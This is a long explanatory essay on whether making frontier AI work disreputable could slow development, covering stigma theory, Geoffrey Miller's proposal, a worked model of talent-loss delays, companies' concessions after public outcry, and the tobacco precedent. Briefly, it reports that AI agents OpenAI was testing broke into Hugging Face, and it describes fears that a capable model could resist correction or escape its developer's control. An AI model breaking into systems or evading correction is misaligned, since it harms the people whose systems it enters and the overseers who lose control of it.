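# Stigmatizing Frontier AI Development: Can Disrepute Cut Off Talent, Capital and Social License?

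## What does it mean to stigmatize AI development, and who proposes it?

Stigmatizing frontier AI development is a proposed way to slow or stop the building of very powerful AI by making the work disreputable. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general AI models. Supporters want people to regard a job at such a company roughly as many now regard a job selling cigarettes. Researchers would then hesitate to join these companies, investors would hesitate to fund them, and the public would stop tolerating what they do. Geoffrey Miller, an American evolutionary psychologist, published the fullest statement of the idea in 2023 and has since argued for it openly.

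The companies say they aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A further stage, superintelligence, would far exceed people at nearly everything. The fear of catastrophe starts with how developers make these models. They train them on vast amounts of data instead of writing out the rules of their behavior, so nobody can yet verify what a model would pursue once it was more capable than the people supervising it. If it pursued the wrong thing, it might also be able to prevent anyone from correcting it. Competition increases the danger because a company that stops to check may fall behind one that does not. Some critics also fear that, even if the models obey, most people will lose the bargaining power that now protects them once human labor is worth nothing.

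People inside the industry share some of these worries. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. All three companies have staff who work on keeping AI controllable. Yet jobs there still bring high pay and considerable prestige, and Miller and those who agree with him want to take away the prestige.

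### What makes disgrace a stigma

In his 1963 book *Stigma*, the sociologist Erving Goffman traced the word to signs that the Greeks cut or burnt into the bodies of slaves, criminals and traitors so that others would know to avoid them. He used it for any attribute that is "deeply discrediting", but added that an attribute is discrediting only in relation to what people expect of the person who has it. He observed that in some American jobs, people without a college degree hid that fact, while in others the few graduates hid their degrees. Working at an AI company could similarly be a source of pride among some people and embarrassment among others.

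Goffman distinguished stigmas of the body, stigmas of race, nation or religion, and blemishes of character that others infer from a person's record. A stigma on AI work would be a blemish of character because it would rest on what somebody has chosen to do. Resigning would remove its cause, though perhaps not the stigma itself. Goffman also described stigmatized people who are neither impressed nor repentant, because their own beliefs protect them and they think others are the ones who fall short. He thought such separate codes of honor were declining in the America of his day, but an AI researcher whose friends are nearly all AI researchers may still live by one.

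The most widely used definition of stigma since Goffman's comes from Link and Phelan's *Conceptualizing Stigma* (2001). They noticed that writers used the word for different things, often without defining it, and proposed reserving it for cases where several components occur together.

The first step in stigmatizing a group is to label it. People ignore most human differences, such as the color of someone's car, and pick out a few as important, which requires them to simplify heavily. "AI researcher" would be a crude label because it covers people who train the largest language models, people who write software for self-driving cars and people who test models for dangerous behavior.

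A label then has to attract a stereotype. Link and Phelan illustrate this with an experiment that Link and others published in 1987. Participants read a description of a person randomly labeled as either a former mental patient or a former back-pain patient. Participants who believed that mental patients are dangerous rejected the supposed mental patient, but the belief made no difference to how they responded to the supposed back-pain patient. So the label did harm by activating a belief that participants already held. Miller thinks that such a stereotype already exists for AI in the reckless scientist of *Frankenstein* and the two centuries of science fiction after it.

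The third component is the separation of "us" from "them". Link and Phelan find this separation in how people talk about illness. A person who *has* cancer or the flu remains one of "us", but people say that someone *is* a schizophrenic.

Status loss and discrimination follow. Discrimination can be direct, as when an employer throws away an application, or structural, as when a stigmatized illness gets less research money and its clinics end up in the poorest districts. Link and Phelan also describe how stigma can work without any act of rejection. People learn early in life how others regard a certain group, and anyone who later joins the group expects the same treatment and withdraws in advance. This may matter more for careers than open hostility, since a graduate who dreads explaining her job to her family can choose not to apply.

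The last component of stigma is power, and it is the hardest one for the proposal to stigmatize AI work to satisfy. Link and Phelan imagine patients in a psychiatric program who call certain doctors "pill pushers", think of them as cold and arrogant, joke about them and avoid them. The patients do everything that stigmatizers do, but the doctors are not a stigmatized group because the patients control nothing the doctors need. Without the condition of power, Link and Phelan point out, the concept would also cover lawyers, politicians and Wall Street investors. To stigmatize a group, people must be able to get the wider culture to accept their label, and must control access to things like jobs, housing and education. A few thousand worried people who despise OpenAI's staff lack this power, and would have to win over the people who hire, lend and regulate.

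Most research on stigma treats it as an undeserved injury and focuses on how to reduce it. Advocates of stigmatizing AI work want to create a stigma deliberately. Link and Phelan's vocabulary is compatible with both attitudes. They prefer "label" to "mark" because a label may be false, as it was for women whose neighbors called them witches. The success of a stigma is therefore not evidence that its targets deserved it.

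### When the disgraced party is a company

Companies have no bodies or ancestry, so their stigmas come almost entirely from conduct. In *A General Theory of Organizational Stigma*, Devers, Dewett and colleagues define organizational stigma as a label that leads a particular group of stakeholders to see a "fundamental, deep-seated flaw" in an organization. They contrast this with reputation, which sets a firm apart from its rivals, whereas stigma leads people to see the firm as just another member of a bad category. A stigmatized AI company could therefore not count on credit for being more careful than its competitors. Anthropic would have the most to lose from that, because its founders presented it as the safety-minded company.

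Devers and colleagues also hold that such stigmas usually stay within one audience. Their example is Wal-Mart, which labor activists called evil while many customers and financial analysts admired it. Hudson, Patterson and Dong (2025), in *Organizational Stigma*, a recent overview of the field, say more generally that each of an organization's audiences makes its own judgment, and that these judgments need not agree. It is therefore important to specify which audience stigmatizes AI companies, since illustrators may loathe a company that pension funds are eager to own.

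*Against all odds* (Hudson, 2008) draws the distinction that matters most for this proposal, between core stigma and event stigma. The advocates want core stigma, which attaches to an organization's purpose and lasts unless it becomes a different organization. Event stigma comes from something that happened, such as an accident, a fraud or a bankruptcy, and an organization can recover from it. For example, a company whose chatbot gives a teenager dangerous advice can apologize, dismiss someone and change the product, but no apology will satisfy people who object to anyone building superintelligence at all.

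Scandals could still lead to stigma. Devers and colleagues argue that an observer who sees a company do something illegitimate may treat it as a lapse, or may conclude that the company's values are entirely opposed to the observer's own. They expect the second conclusion when the act was severe and when the company could have avoided it. One grave event or a run of smaller ones can be enough. A company under this kind of suspicion can try to shed the offending business, as Lehman Brothers and Capital One did in 2007 when they closed their units for risky home loans. Google could in principle do that with its AI laboratory, but OpenAI and Anthropic could not, because AI development is their whole business.

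Organizations can survive core stigma. Hudson criticized earlier scholars for overlooking how long disreputable organizations last, and Hudson and Okhuysen (2009), in *Not with a Ten-Foot Pole*, examined how one type, men's bathhouses, survived. The bathhouses avoided negative attention and limited the transfer of stigma to their customers, suppliers and regulators. Advocates of an AI stigma rely on this kind of transfer, hoping that disgrace will spread from a laboratory to its funders and chip suppliers. The bathhouses show that an organization can resist that spread, but they were small and could keep quiet, which a company with hundreds of millions of users can hardly do.

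A related idea is social license, the continuing acceptance by the public and local communities that an industry needs beyond its legal permits. The term is a metaphor, since nobody issues this license, but losing it has practical effects. In *Social Licence and Environmental Protection*, Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton asked why some businesses do more for the environment than the law requires, and distinguished the social license from a regulatory and an economic one. The three affect each other. Public pressure can lead to stricter enforcement and tighter permits, and the law can expand what communities are able to demand. A company can lose its social license without its staff being stigmatized. For example, a town may refuse a data center because of its noise and water use without thinking any less of the engineers.

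### Criticism, boycotts and bans

A person can criticize something as wrong or dangerous without damaging anyone's standing. For example, the heads of AI companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk with no visible loss of status. Miller sees this as the weakness of purely technical warnings. He argues that listeners do not believe someone who says an industry is gambling with their children's lives and then treats the people running it as respected colleagues.

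In a consumer boycott, buyers withhold money from a company, usually until it meets some demand, but they don't necessarily see its employees as tainted. One participant in a discussion with Miller in 2025 proposed boycotting every large technology company that funds AGI research, arguing that switching browsers or search engines is a smaller request than shunning an acquaintance. Miller answered that hundreds of millions of people will not give up Gmail or Windows, though he allowed that boycotts might be a useful supplement. A boycott needs many people to accept a small inconvenience, while personal stigma needs the relatively few who know AI developers to do something unpleasant.

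A legal ban, such as an international treaty against building superintelligence, relies on state force rather than opinion, so it would bind even a researcher who felt no shame. Miller argues that law and stigma need each other, because police and soldiers will not enforce a rule against rich and determined people unless they already believe the rule is right. He also argues that stigma is faster, since it can begin before any election or treaty. It could plausibly begin that early, but his arguments do not settle how quickly it would grow strong enough to matter.

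### Miller's proposal from 2023 to 2025

Miller entered his May 2023 essay in a contest that asked how likely it was that someone would develop AGI by January 2043. He observed that forecasts depend on how hard the technical problem is and how many resources go into it, and that forecasters argued about the difficulty while assuming that resources would keep growing. He argued that public anger might prove this assumption wrong, because a strong enough moral backlash could cut off talent, funding, suppliers and legal permission. AGI would then arrive much later than expected.

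He expected the anger to come from fairly ordinary harms that don't involve superintelligence. One was job loss, particularly among lawyers, accountants, programmers and other professionals, who are educated, politically active and, once unemployed, have time to organize. He guessed that this would take five to twenty years. The others were sexual uses of AI, from fake pornography of real people to artificial companions, and violence with hacked cars or drones. He thought these harms would attach existing fears to a real industry, and that the larger fear of superintelligence could then have an effect.

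The essay makes very strong claims about how far the stigma might go. Miller imagined parents disowning AI workers, spouses divorcing them and landlords turning them away, and he wrote that the field would come to seem about as reputable as arms dealing or worse. He argued for this from moral psychology and from analogies with other taboos. He called the likelihood of a backlash "fairly high" but gave no number, and he did not estimate how much delay a given level of disrepute would cause. His forecast was a conjecture, but he proposed a mechanism that others could examine.

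Miller also framed the essay as only a forecast. He said he took no position on whether a backlash would be good, and he ruled out violence as wrong for the purpose and self-defeating. But he soon dropped that neutrality in replies to readers, where he described the task as getting the right amount of stigma, enough to pause AI for a few decades but not so much that anyone got hurt. One reader objected that nobody can measure out public anger in that way.

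Miller then dropped the detachment in an argument about 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and lists jobs. The organization grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and many of its readers worry about AI. Miller objected to its listing positions at OpenAI and similar companies because he saw a listing as moral approval. He said its audience should denounce the companies and discourage people from joining them. He argued that a decade of trying to influence the companies from inside had failed, and that nobody can credibly condemn an industry while sending it recruits.

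By 2025 Miller was calling for the condemnation of individuals. He was responding to Nate Soares, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. Soares had urged people to say more bravely what they think about the risks. Miller agreed but went further, arguing that people should also pass moral judgment on those who lead the industry, work in it, fund it, lobby for it or defend it online, including those who do safety work at the companies. He proposed ostracizing them first, then offering a way back to those who leave and tell the public what they saw.

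The replies exposed several weaknesses in the tactic. A researcher at OpenAI who works on alignment, the effort to make AI act as people intend, said he was one of the people the tactic was supposed to deter and doubted it would work. He found comparisons with Nazi crimes abhorrent, and they made him less willing to talk to the people who made them. He is only one person and has an obvious interest, but he belongs to the group Miller needs to influence.

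Another participant thought the timing was wrong. He argued that when someone calls a respected person evil, onlookers must decide whether the accused or the accuser is the bad one. Disapproving of a meat-eater works where nearly everyone is vegetarian, but where hardly anyone is, the vegetarian loses standing that he needed for persuasion. Miller conceded that a tiny minority can lose standing this way, but denied that people worried about AI are one. Polls suggest to him that most people are worried but lack common knowledge, meaning that they don't know others think the same. His critic cited a survey in which 55 percent of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority and 12 percent disagreed, and said he was confused that a view could seem both so popular and so marginal. It can seem both because people can agree with a pollster without giving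 anything up, while a stigma needs people who will turn down a job, an investment or a friend.

### Who else asks for it

Others in the same discussions shared Miller's support for stigma. One supported a stigma on people who build frontier AI, but wanted to spare those who are merely associated with the field. Another, who had joined several protests outside the companies' offices, favored a stigma on working there. He asked for practical advice on how to hold a moral line with acquaintances at AI companies without destroying all of his friendships, and nobody in the exchange seems to have had a good answer.

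The better-known campaign groups mostly ask for legal limits on AI development rather than stigma. PauseAI, a network of volunteers founded in 2023, wants an international agreement to pause the training of the most powerful general models. Stop AI, whose members have blocked the entrances of OpenAI's offices, wants a permanent ban. ControlAI lobbies legislators to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Soares and his MIRI colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, call for governments to halt the work by treaty.

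All of these are demands for state action. Protesters outside an office may embarrass the employees who walk past, and some may hope to, but people can demand a treaty without believing that shame will make employees quit. Similarly, someone who urges friends to refuse jobs at AI companies does not necessarily accept Miller's theory, since she may only want them to avoid taking part in work she thinks is wrong.

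### What exactly would be in disgrace

Advocates slide easily between different targets, and what they ask of the public changes with each.

The narrowest target is the goal of building superintelligence. Stigmatizing only that goal would spare nearly all of what people call AI, including translation, medical imaging and driverless cars. Miller has agreed that developers of such specialized systems should be left alone, and has wished for better words to mark the difference. The lack of such words is an obstacle because stigma spreads through labels, and people use the label "AI" for both.

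A second target is the companies. They are easy to name, and they have customers, lenders and landlords who can respond to the stigma. But Google and Microsoft do much besides frontier AI, and condemning a company also condemns its accountants and cleaners.

Particular jobs are a third possible target. An advocate could condemn capabilities work, which makes models more powerful, but exempt safety work, which tries to keep them controllable. Miller rejects this exemption because he thinks safety staff lend respectability to the rest. Others who want a stigma would keep the exemption. Whether safety work is exempt affects whether the most worried employees feel pressure to leave.

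The last possible target is the people themselves, and it matters whether that means chief executives, senior researchers, every employee or also the investors. The critic who warned of duels advised targeting only the chief executives, since they have less moral credit with the public than ordinary researchers do. Miller wants to stigmatize all of these groups because, he argues, people blame individuals far more readily than goals or market forces. Several of his allies would call the work evil but would not say the same of the people who do it.

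## By what steps would disrepute slow AI development?

Miller calls talent, funding, suppliers and legal permission the four chokepoints of AI development. At each one, a bad opinion of AI slows research only if many people act on it.

### Four ways to starve a company

Miller begins with talent. The public must disapprove of AI research and blame the researchers as well as their bosses. The researchers' friends, parents and partners must share that view and show it. Their disapproval must matter more to the researchers than the pay, the interest of the work and whatever belief brought them to it. The researchers must then leave frontier AI altogether instead of joining a rival company. Finally, their old company must be unable to find equally good replacements.

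Miller thinks researchers would give in to stigma easily. He contrasts them with people who study behavior genetics or intelligence, who have faced hostility for decades and are by now a self-selected, thick-skinned group. AI researchers are used to admiration, and they could move to well-paid work in computer games, cybersecurity or cryptocurrency. But those other fields still exist, staffed by people who don't much care what others think. AI companies could end up with similar staff, so the weakest point in the argument is that researchers who leave could be replaced. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, told Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that if Anthropic announced it was slowing down, its rivals would be delighted, partly because they could then hire the people who want to be at the frontier. A stigma on the whole field would make moving to a rival less attractive,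 but only to people who feel the stigma.

For stigma to cut off funding, investors must come to see AI as many of them see tobacco or weapons, and sell their shares or refuse to buy. Other investors must not take their place at nearly the same price, and the company must be unable to pay for research out of its own revenue. Miller expects a laboratory's disgrace to spread to its parent or backer, so that shareholders would sell their shares in Google or Microsoft until the company got rid of the offending unit or a hostile buyer did so. He also hopes that the offices managing rich families' wealth will consider those families' grandchildren. This process is most likely to fail when less scrupulous investors step in. Miller concedes that some would, but warns that they could lose heavily if the stigma lasted. They would lose only if it also hurt the company's earnings, since otherwise they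 would have bought good shares cheaply. The evidence on divestment bears on how far disapproval can raise the cost of capital.

For a supplier boycott to slow AI development, suppliers would have to fear for their own reputations, value them above the AI company's business, and sell something the company cannot get elsewhere. Miller's list of suppliers ranges from chip, cloud computing and banking companies to caterers and janitors. The suppliers that could do the most damage by refusing also have the strongest reason not to refuse. An AI company can quickly find another caterer but could not easily replace its chips, and Nvidia, the leading chip designer, would be giving up its main business because it earns most of its revenue from AI.

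One reader objected to Miller that pornography has grown into a huge industry despite stigma. Miller answered that a few people with a camera can make pornography for a few thousand dollars, while an AI company needs large investments, skilled staff, rented computers and a long lease, and so offers more points of attack. That distinction is fair, but Miller's reply does less to answer the reader's other worry, that stigma would leave decisions about AI to people who are comfortable working out of public view.

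The route through law has the most steps. People must care enough about AI to vote on it, and legislators must turn the public's unease into a rule about training or releasing particular models. The rule must survive the industry's lobbying, agencies must enforce it, and the work must not move abroad. Miller thinks stigma helps at several of these steps. He argues that the horror of mustard gas in the First World War made it easier to agree on banning chemical weapons, and that American states legalized cannabis as the shame of using it faded. He also expects a public hostile to AI to report people who break a ban.

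Some of the early steps appeared in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and in September an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, collected the reaction. In one national poll, nearly eight in ten Americans favored slowing or stopping AI development. Soares went to Washington to meet one member of Congress, and about six came with questions. But when the pollster David Shor ranked 39 issues by their importance to voters, AI was only 22nd, even after its importance had risen as much in one week as in the previous year.

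The legislation then stalled. According to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*, senators of both parties were debating in September a power to block unsafe models, but Congress left for its pre-election break and had not moved the proposal forward by late October. Passing a specific law in time is the step most likely to fail. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that Congress can take several years to act, and that in those years AI could go from an amusing toy to something like a country of geniuses.

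### How much delay would a shortage of researchers cause?

Suppose the talent chain holds, at least in part. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an AI company needs 36 months to reach some level of capability. If 20 percent of its researchers then refuse to work there and it replaces half of them with equally good people, its research labor falls by 10 percent.

Progress would slow by less than 10 percent, because researchers partly duplicate each other's work and wait for the same computers. Suppose the speed of progress is proportional to labor to the power 0.4, so that doubling the staff would make progress only about 32 percent faster. With 10 percent less labor, the speed would be 0.9 to the power 0.4, or about 0.96, of the old one, a slowdown of about 4 percent. Work that would have taken 36 months would take about 37.5, so the refusal of a fifth of the researchers would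 delay it by roughly a month and a half.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Labor left | Speed of progress | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 96% | 1.5 |
| The company replaces nobody | 80% | 91% | 3.4 |
| The company replaces nine in ten | 98% | 99% | 0.3 |
| Half of all researchers refuse | 75% | 89% | 4.4 |
| Power of 0.2 instead of 0.4 | 90% | 98% | 0.8 |
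| Power of 0.7 | 90% | 93% | 2.8 |
| Progress falls in step with labor (power of 1) | 90% | 90% | 4.0 |
| The refusals start after two years | 90% in the last year | 96% in the last year | 0.5 |

Each of these changes produces a delay of less than five months. If every researcher refused and the company replaced half of them, the delay would be only about eleven and a half months. The form of the equation may be wrong for losses that large, since a company that lost its whole staff at once would presumably be in chaos. For moderate losses, though, the delay depends less on how many researchers refuse than on how many the company can replace.

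The example also treats all researchers as equally productive. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and the best 20 do a fifth of the useful work. If ten of those 20 left and nobody could match them, the company would lose 10 percent of its effective labor, as much as it lost when 200 people refused and it replaced half of them. Ten resignations are much easier to imagine than 200. But the best researchers have colleagues who know their methods, so few would remain irreplaceable for three years, and one who moves to a rival does not slow the industry.

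Automation probably weakens the effect further. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. It used its own models to rate the work. In June it had said that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted. Neither figure measures the share of research labor that AI supplies. If that share were 26 percent, however, and AI could do the same work as people, losing a tenth of the human labor would remove only 7.4 percent of the total and cause a delay of 1.1 months. If the share were 80 percent, the delay would be about nine days. Automation might also shorten the time the company needs. If it needed only 18 months, the original refusals would delay it by about three weeks.

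On the other hand, as AI takes over the routine work, the few people who choose the questions and check the results could become the scarcest part of the process. Progress might then slow nearly in proportion to how many of them left, so it would matter a great deal whether they felt ashamed. Nobody knows yet which effect will be larger. Either way, a stigma that takes years to build may arrive after most of the work is done.

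### Pressure without starvation

Disgrace can also affect a company that keeps all its staff and money. In late 2026 Wiblin called for a stronger effort to hold AI companies to account through objections from their own employees, investigative journalism and informed public criticism. He argued that this has worked remarkably well for the effort people have put into it. One reason is that many people in the companies want to do the right thing. The other is that companies fear they will find it harder to keep and hire people if their staff come to see them as the bad guys. Wiblin also thinks events are moving too fast to wait for governments each time.

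Disrepute works like the threat of a strike, which succeeds best when managers concede before anyone walks out. The company's misconduct must become known, and its employees or recruits must care about it. Managers must then expect to lose more by refusing to change than by changing. The prospect of losing a few valuable employees or recruits may be enough to persuade them.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the same lever from the employer's side. Amodei tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices made them choose it. He claims that once a few candidates have done this, other companies almost always take much more interest in the practice. He is not a neutral witness, since the story supports his reason for founding Anthropic. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked the idea but noted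 that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice that had little to do with their choice.

The pressure gives a company a reason to change only if better conduct would lift the stigma. Some critics of AI companies would think just as badly of them even if they behaved better. Holly Elmore, who directs PauseAI US, said in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, an interview with Liron Shapira, "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic." In Hudson's terms, she attaches a core stigma to Anthropic, which the company could escape only if it stopped being a frontier AI company.

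Miller and Wiblin therefore need different things from the public. Wiblin's method depends on people thinking better of a company that corrects itself, but a better reputation also helps the company recruit. Miller would see that as a setback, because the company would still be trying to build superintelligence. The two kinds of criticism might support each other if a company gave in to moderate critics because it feared its staff would otherwise start to agree with Elmore. But a company gains less by improving as more people come to share her view.

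### What companies gave up after an outcry

OpenAI made a quick and fairly complete concession in 2024. That May, Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that employees who left the company had to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it, and that those who refused could lose their vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. For some people this was most of what they owned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, though Piper then published company documents that contained it and had his signature. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released most of them from the promise.

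The demand was specific and easy to meet, and OpenAI needed the goodwill of the people with the grievance. Outsiders could also check whether OpenAI had complied by asking former staff. But departing employees still owed the company confidentiality, and in June a group of current and former staff of AI companies published an open letter asking for wider protection when they warned the public about risks. The episode had no visible effect on how fast OpenAI developed its models.

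OpenAI's retreat over its corporate structure is harder to interpret. In December 2024 it announced a plan that would have ended its nonprofit parent's control of the business. Former employees and civic groups protested, and in May 2025 the company said the nonprofit would stay in control, though it still later removed the cap on investors' profits. Disrepute explains only part of the retreat, because OpenAI had also been negotiating with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who had legal powers over the change.

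Anthropic's reversal in 2026 concerned a federal AI safety bill that it had been showing to members of Congress. *Politico* published a confidential draft on October 16. As Stanciuc (2026) described it in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal court. Wiblin added that each order would expire after 45 days, and that the bill would stop states from requiring companies to publish safety plans or report incidents.

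Critics compared Anthropic's draft bill unfavorably with the FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties had introduced in July. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal policy group, was less harsh at first. In remarks quoted in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he called it a "pretty reasonable AI safety bill" but thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act in key ways. He suggested that it might be weaker because Anthropic had been in conflict with the Trump administration, and a president who disliked the company could abuse a broad power to shut down models. Wiblin also accepted this as a possible reason.

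Two days after the leak, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, promised to revise the wording on state laws. Cimino said in a reply, which Mowshowitz reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, that states should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's capacity to shut down a model. But he kept the plan for Commerce to go through a court, and Wiblin noted that the company was still not offering states any power of their own to halt training or deployment.

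Anthropic's stated position moved much further on November 30, when Amodei proposed five principles for legislation, including independent audits and a limit on how fast companies may use AI to build better AI. He now wrote that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and let states adopt stricter rules. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he would let regulators block training and internal use, as well as releases, where the risk was unacceptable. The company also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks.

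That postponement is about as long as the whole delay in the worked example, and Anthropic made it without losing a fifth of its researchers. But it covers only one model at one company, and the outcry over the bill may not have caused it. Amodei had already called for slower progress in September, before the leak, and he says the postponement was not a response to any incident. He had also publicly fought a 2025 attempt to override state laws without replacing them with federal law. The critics may only have pushed the company's lobbyists back toward what its chief executive was saying in public. That is still useful, and it suggests that outcry works best on a company that has made promises.

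Much stayed the same. Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Calvin's list of Anthropic's other conduct, which Mowshowitz discussed in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, includes deals for $500 billion worth of computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei answered with examples of costly restraint, such as delaying a model and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Bullock had been fairly kind about the draft but was much less kind after the November essay. In comments reprinted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), he pointed out that Anthropic had supported exactly one federal bill, which did none of the sensible things in the essay.

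### Does outcry lead to law or replace it?

Law could matter more than a direct loss of staff or money, because companies can replace lost staff and investors. If a worried researcher refuses a job, someone without scruples can take it, and if a pension fund sells its shares, a less scrupulous investor can buy them. But no company can legally do what a statute forbids all of them to do.

Even a modest rule can delay development more than a large refusal. Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. Suppose the 36-month path in the earlier example included four such models. If all work stopped during each wait, the rule would add eight to twelve months. The true delay would be shorter, since people and older models would keep working, but it could easily exceed six weeks. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: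 Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself. Four such waits would add less than two months, even if all work stopped during each one. Anthropic's wait may be shorter partly because a company that waits alone has to worry about rivals that don't.

Stigma might therefore slow AI development mainly by making legislators willing to act. It could also have the opposite effect, because a company can respond with a voluntary measure that calms the public anger needed to pass a bill. Amodei describes Anthropic's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so the company could drop them once attention moved elsewhere. In Mowshowitz's view, something similar has already happened, as AI companies have only partly kept the promise they made in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

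A company under pressure can also offer to write the law. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, feared that Anthropic's draft would use up a rare moment when Congress was ready to act, and so prevent stronger rules later. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, object similarly to the November proposals, arguing that nobody can reliably judge how dangerous a future model will be, so case-by-case approval may let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". On that view, a law could protect the industry's reputation while barely changing its pace.

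On the other hand, a company that has accepted burdensome limits has a commercial reason to want its competitors under the same limits. Amodei says self-regulation is not enough, because one company that ignores the rules could endanger everyone. To test how much this means in practice, Bullock has suggested that others write the strong federal bill Amodei's essay describes, and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports the bill.

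## What did disgrace do to the tobacco industry?

The cigarette business is probably the most disreputable legal industry in the United States, so it is a good test of whether disgrace can deprive companies of staff, money and public permission. Americans smoke far less than they did in the 1960s, but the companies still find workers and investors and earn billions. It is also hard to tell how much of the fall in smoking came from disgrace rather than from prices, lawsuits and laws.

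### From the Surgeon General's report to today

In January 1964 the U.S. Surgeon General, Luther Terry, published a report concluding that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Congress required warning labels from 1966 and banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from 1971. Tobacco companies disputed the science for decades. In 1994 the chief executives of seven of them told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

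That same year, internal papers from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson reached the press, and states began suing the industry for the cost of treating sick smokers. The lawsuits eventually made millions of company documents public, including proof that executives had long known much of what they denied. In 1998 Philip Morris and three other companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states. It required the industry to pay the states $206 billion over 25 years, which *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* describes as the largest payment to the public by any industry in history. The settlement also restricted advertising and funded a new foundation to campaign against smoking.

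The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, has tracked adult smoking through a household survey throughout the period. The latest figure, which is preliminary, comes from the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. Adult Cigarette Smoking Continued to Fall in 2025* (2026).

| Year | Adults who smoked | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 42.4% | A year after the Surgeon General's report |
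| 1990 | 25.5% | California starts advertising against the industry |
| 1998 | 24.1% | The Master Settlement Agreement |
| 2022 | 11.6% | |
| 2024 | 9.9% | First year below 10% |
| 2025 | 9.1% | |

The adult smoking rate fell by a little over half a percentage point a year both before and after the settlement, but as a proportion of those still smoking, the decline accelerated from about 1.7 percent a year to about 3.6 percent. The 1990s are hard to reconcile with the view that disgrace reduced smoking, because the industry's reputation collapsed in that decade while adult smoking barely changed. Part of the reason is that in 1992 the CDC began counting people who smoke only on some days. But smoking among high school students rose for most of the decade, and in 1993 Philip Morris cut the price of Marlboro by about 40 cents a pack.

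### Teaching people to distrust an industry

In tobacco control, denormalization means making smoking seem abnormal. Industry denormalization applies the same idea to tobacco companies. Its supporters see cigarette companies roughly as malaria doctors see mosquitoes, as carriers of the disease, and they want the public to focus on the companies instead of blaming smokers.

California was the first to try this on a large scale. Its voters raised the cigarette tax in 1988 and set aside some of the money for education. In 1990 the state broadcast a commercial in which an actor playing a tobacco executive tells colleagues that they need thousands of new smokers a day to replace those who quit or die. One of the program's lasting themes was that the tobacco industry lies. Florida started its Truth campaign for teenagers in April 1998, and a national version followed in 2000, run by the foundation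 that the settlement created. In one national advertisement, young people piled 1,200 body bags outside the New York headquarters of Philip Morris to represent a day's deaths. The campaign told teenagers that adults in suits were manipulating them, which made refusing a cigarette an act of rebellion, and it rarely told them not to smoke.

Public health researchers reviewed 56 studies of campaigns against the tobacco industry, reported in 60 articles through 2010, and judged the support for the method "robust". Youth smoking fell nearly twice as fast in states with these campaigns as in states without them. Young people who had seen more of the national Truth campaign were 20 percent less likely to start smoking over seven years. Evaluators credited Truth with roughly 22 percent of the decline in youth smoking in the years up to 2002, a large share for one set of advertisements, though it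 leaves most of the decline to other causes.

There are many of these studies, but their designs are fairly weak. Two thirds were cross-sectional, meaning they compared people at one time or surveyed different samples at several times, and only four followed the same people over time. A teenager who already dislikes smoking may remember the advertisements better and think worse of the companies, so a link between distrust and not smoking does not show which came first. States that pay for these campaigns may also be more likely to raise cigarette taxes. The foundation behind the national Truth campaign paid for at least twelve of the studies that evaluated the campaign.

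Randomized trials avoid most of these problems, but in three of them, researchers showed students advertisements about industry manipulation and found no reduction in their intention to smoke. The reviewers answered that a few advertisements in an experiment cannot reproduce years of exposure, and that in one trial only 34 percent of participants had recognized the theme of the ads. That is plausible, but it means the case for the campaigns depends on observational studies, where other causes are hardest to rule out. The effect may also fade. Four years after Florida's campaign ended, youth smoking there had risen by 6.8 percent, even though most young people still remembered the campaign.

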